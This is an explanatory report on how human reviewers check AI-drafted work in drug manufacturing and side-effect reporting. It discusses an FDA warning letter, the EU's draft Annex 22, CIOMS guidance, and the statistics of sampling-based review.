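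Together, the rules cover the reviewer's qualifications and authority to disagree. A quality unit that rejects a specification is in a much stronger position than a junior doctor who overrides a device, because the regulations make rejection part of the unit's job. But the rules do not limit how many documents one person may approve in a day, whereas the cervical screening rules set a daily limit on slides.

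FDA applied the first of these rules to AI in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2 to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create its specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA replied that the company had to check these documents for accuracy and compliance, and that its failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c). DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting these regulations.

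The company had also sold drugs without *process validation*, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. It told the inspectors it had not known about this requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. Someone who checked every sentence of the AI's documents could still have missed the problem if they didn't know what the regulations require. This looks like a lack of qualification as much as a lack of review, although FDA did not cite 21 CFR 211.25.

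If the company resumes production, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for these tasks. FDA did not say how thorough that review must be, so a quality unit that signed each draft after a quick skim might satisfy the wording.

The letter is also a poor guide to how FDA would treat a company that did review its AI drafts, but badly. Purolea had more basic problems, including insects in the plant and finished products not tested for microbes. FDA would probably have objected to these no matter who wrote the documents. An attorney interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI.

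### Checking a specification and a deviation report

Suppose an AI tool drafts a cough syrup's specification, the list of tests every batch must pass. The draft sets sensible limits for strength, acidity and appearance but omits the test for a poisonous contaminant that sometimes occurs in one of the ingredients. A reviewer who checks only the limits in the draft will find nothing wrong. She needs to start from an independent list, such as the official standards for the ingredients, and check that the draft includes each required test.

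If the reviewer doesn't notice that the syrup's specification omits a test, no batch will get that test. A company that makes 50 batches of 20,000 bottles a year would sell a million bottles without it, whereas a radiologist who misses an error in a drafted report usually puts one patient at risk. But the company needs only one specification for the syrup, so the reviewer can spend a whole day on it, which a radiologist cannot do for one X-ray.

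A *deviation report* explains why production departed from the normal process and whether the product is still acceptable. Suppose a tank used to mix syrup appears to have reached 48°C, above its 45°C limit. The AI drafts a report that attributes the reading to a faulty sensor and concludes that the syrup is unaffected. The reviewer should check the sensor's calibration record, the readings from any other thermometer and the batch's test results. If the sensor was accurate, the syrup overheated. If it was faulty, she also needs to ask which earlier batches relied on it, which the draft doesn't address.

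Unlike a radiologist, the reviewer may also have a reason to accept the draft, because rejecting a batch costs her employer money and a faulty sensor is the more convenient explanation. The quality unit's authority protects her only if managers respect it.

An FDA inspector can later check the reviewer's work by reading the same calibration record and seeing whether it supports the report. But inspectors can read only some of a company's documents, and patients may have taken the syrup before an inspector sees the record.

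### Europe's draft Annex 22

The European Union is preparing more specific guidance in an annex to its guide on good manufacturing practice. The draft, published in July 2025 and reproduced in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI in *critical* uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. (PIC/S is an international association of inspection authorities.)

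For critical uses, the draft allows only models that are *static*, meaning they do not keep learning during use, and *deterministic*, meaning the same input always gives the same output. This rules out generative AI and large language models. Companies may use these for less critical work if qualified, trained staff are responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

It is unclear whether using AI to draft the cough syrup specification would count as critical. The specification clearly affects product quality, but a person must approve it before it takes effect. If that approval made the drafting non-critical, safety would depend on the reviewer.

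The draft connects human review with how thoroughly a company has tested its model. If a person makes the final decision and the company has therefore tested the model less, PIC/S recommends that the company:

- describe the operator's responsibility as part of the model's intended use
- monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance," as for any other manual process
- keep records of the review, which may have to cover every output if the process is critical or the testing was limited

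This is a more direct request to monitor reviewers than anything in FDA's special controls for image analyzers. To see why monitoring matters, suppose a camera with AI inspects 10,000 vials of an injectable drug, 50 of which contain a glass particle. It rejects 48 of these and 200 good vials. An operator then examines the 248 rejected vials and returns those she considers good.

| | Without the operator | With the operator |
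|---|---|---|
| Good vials discarded | 200 | 10 |
| Defective vials that leave the factory | 2 | 7 |

The operator saves 190 good vials but also returns five defective ones. She cannot catch the two that the camera missed, because she never sees them. To have a chance of catching them, she would have to examine all 10,000 vials, and the company would lose most of the time the camera saves.

A company that monitored only the operator's consistency would not discover the five defective vials, since an operator who returned every vial would be perfectly consistent. The company would need to plant vials with known particles among the rejects and count how many she returns. The draft lets the company choose the measure. Its monitoring provision also applies only where the company has reduced its testing of the model, although operators may trust a thoroughly tested camera even more.

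Under another provision, a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company would have to know how well that process worked. For example, a manufacturer that had never measured how many particles its human inspectors missed would need to do so before it could approve a camera for the same inspection.

Under the draft, companies should also examine which features influenced a model's decisions during testing, for example with heatmaps. The people who approve the test results have time to study the heatmaps. If these show that the model has been responding to scratches on the glass instead of particles, the company can correct the model before any operator relies on it.

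The annex may change before it takes effect. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI in drug manufacturing. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted rules that depend on how critical the use is, rather than a categorical ban. EMA scheduled an expert workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026, and was reassessing the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The minutes of a June 16 meeting list publication for early 2027 (EMA, 2026).

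Allowing language models in critical uses would make the reviewer's job harder, because their errors are less predictable than those of a deterministic camera.

### Reviewing reports of side effects

Drug companies and regulators collect reports of possible side effects, a task called *pharmacovigilance*. The most detailed advice on AI in this field is *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Experts from companies, regulators and universities contributed to the report, which is not legally binding.

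Suppose a woman tells a drug company in a letter that her father fainted and spent a night in the hospital after starting a new drug. AI software extracts the drug, the event, the dates and other details into a database. A reviewer compares each entry with the letter and looks for facts that the software left out. If the software recorded the fainting but not the hospital stay, the case may look less serious than it was, and the company may take longer to act on it.

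CIOMS describes a trial of this kind of software at a drug company, in which GPT-4 filled in the database fields before people checked them. The software extracted an average of 69.4 pieces of information per case, of which 2.4 needed correction. It saved about 20 minutes per case, or 39% of the processing time. Only four professionals took part in the comparison with manual processing, so the saving is uncertain.

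The number of corrections could also make the software look better than it was. If reviewers noticed and corrected only 60% of the errors, then 2.4 corrections per case would mean that the software made 4 errors per case and 1.6 remained after review. Models newer than GPT-4 probably make fewer mistakes, but CIOMS warns that each remaining mistake may then be easier to miss.

Other tasks, such as finding duplicate safety reports, are too large for people to review in full. A patient, a doctor and a drug company may each report the same case, and the duplicates can make a side effect look more common than it is. One regulatory agency uses software to search for duplicates among more than 30 million reports, and about 8,000 new ones arrive every day. When its medical reviewers study a series of cases, they can look at a group of suspected duplicates and check the report that the software chose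 to represent them. If the software has grouped reports about two different patients, one patient may be left out of the count.

The reviewers can see which reports the software grouped, but not which duplicates it missed. An early version found only 13% of the known duplicate pairs in one dataset, but every pair it identified was correct, so someone who reviewed only those pairs would have found no errors. The agency has since improved the software considerably, but CIOMS reports that the agency did not yet have a solid plan for checking that the performance lasts.

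### From full review to sampling

CIOMS suggests that companies may start with a high level of human review and reduce it as they gain confidence in the software. One company described in the CIOMS report uses AI to translate side-effect reports into English. Human translators have checked every translation since the software's launch in 2021, and fewer than 10% now need correction. The company is therefore considering checking only a sample, whose size could vary by language if necessary.

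Checking a random sample of reports instead of every report changes the purpose of the review from correcting errors to judging whether the software is still good enough to use without full review. Suppose the software translates 10,000 reports a year and makes a serious error in 1% of them. Translators who check every report and catch 60% of the errors leave 40 of the 100 uncorrected. If they check a random 300 reports instead, they will see only about three of the errors, and about 97 or more will remain.

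If the translators find no serious errors among the 300, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But if the sample is divided equally among six languages, each language has only 50 reports. Even if the translators find no errors among the 50 Chinese reports, the error rate in Chinese could still be as high as about 6%. A company that introduces a new language should therefore check more reports in that language than in one it has used for years.

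These figures are reliable only if translators find every error in the sample. A low correction rate alone does not show that they do, so the company should ask a second translator to reread some accepted translations before it reduces its review.

The company also tracks a *BLEU score*, which measures how closely the AI's wording matches reference translations. The score has the same weakness as edit distance, since it barely changes if the software drops the word "not" from a sentence.

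CIOMS recommends matching the level of oversight to the possible impact of an undetected mistake. A company could therefore review every report of a death and sample the rest, whereas a purely random sample would give a report of a mild rash the same chance of review as a report of a death. After a software update, the company should concentrate on the cases that the update affects. If the software starts to miss signs that a case was serious, reviewers could check every case it classed as non-serious until the company understands the problem.

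Random sampling works poorly for very rare errors. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of a million have a duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of being duplicates. Reviewers could check thousands of random pairs without finding any duplicates that the software had missed. They would need a test set with known duplicates, and even that could be misleading if it contained only easy-to-find duplicates.

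### How this compares with the approach to devices

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten principles, released jointly with FDA in January, for using AI to produce or analyze evidence about drugs, including in manufacturing and after a drug goes on sale. The eighth is the most relevant to reviewers because it calls for assessments of "the complete system including human-AI interactions." Under this principle, testing GPT-4's accuracy on side-effect reports would not be enough if a company relied on people to correct the model's mistakes.

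The FDA and EMA principles are very short and do not specify a test, a number of reviewers or an acceptable detection rate. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA provide guiding principles for AI in drug development*, notes that they are not formal guidance but expects them to influence future guidance. EMA plans to consult in the second quarter of 2027 on questions and answers about AI in pharmacovigilance, according to its minutes.

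For now, regulators learn different things about the reviewers of devices and drugs:

| | Devices | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reviewer | A clinician outside the manufacturer | An employee or contractor of the drug company |
| Evidence before use | Often a test in which representative users work with the device | Mainly the reviewer's qualifications and the company's own validation |
| Oversight during use | Largely up to the hospital | Inspectors can examine training records and approved documents |
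| Main gap | Whether the actual reviewers resemble those in the test | Whether the reviewers can catch the AI's errors |

Drug companies have much less experience with tests like the reader studies used for devices. CIOMS acknowledges that few pharmacovigilance studies have tested people and AI together. It recommends that participants in such tests have the same qualifications as the people who will do the work, and that the tests account for differences between participants. It also suggests checking whether reviewers can easily spot the AI's errors and whether the combined process works better than a fully manual one.

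Inspectors could narrow the gap for drugs without waiting for new studies if companies kept the AI's original drafts. An inspector could compare a sample of these drafts with the versions the quality unit approved to see what the reviewers changed. The inspector would also have to check the approved versions against the underlying records, because an unchanged draft may have been correct from the start.
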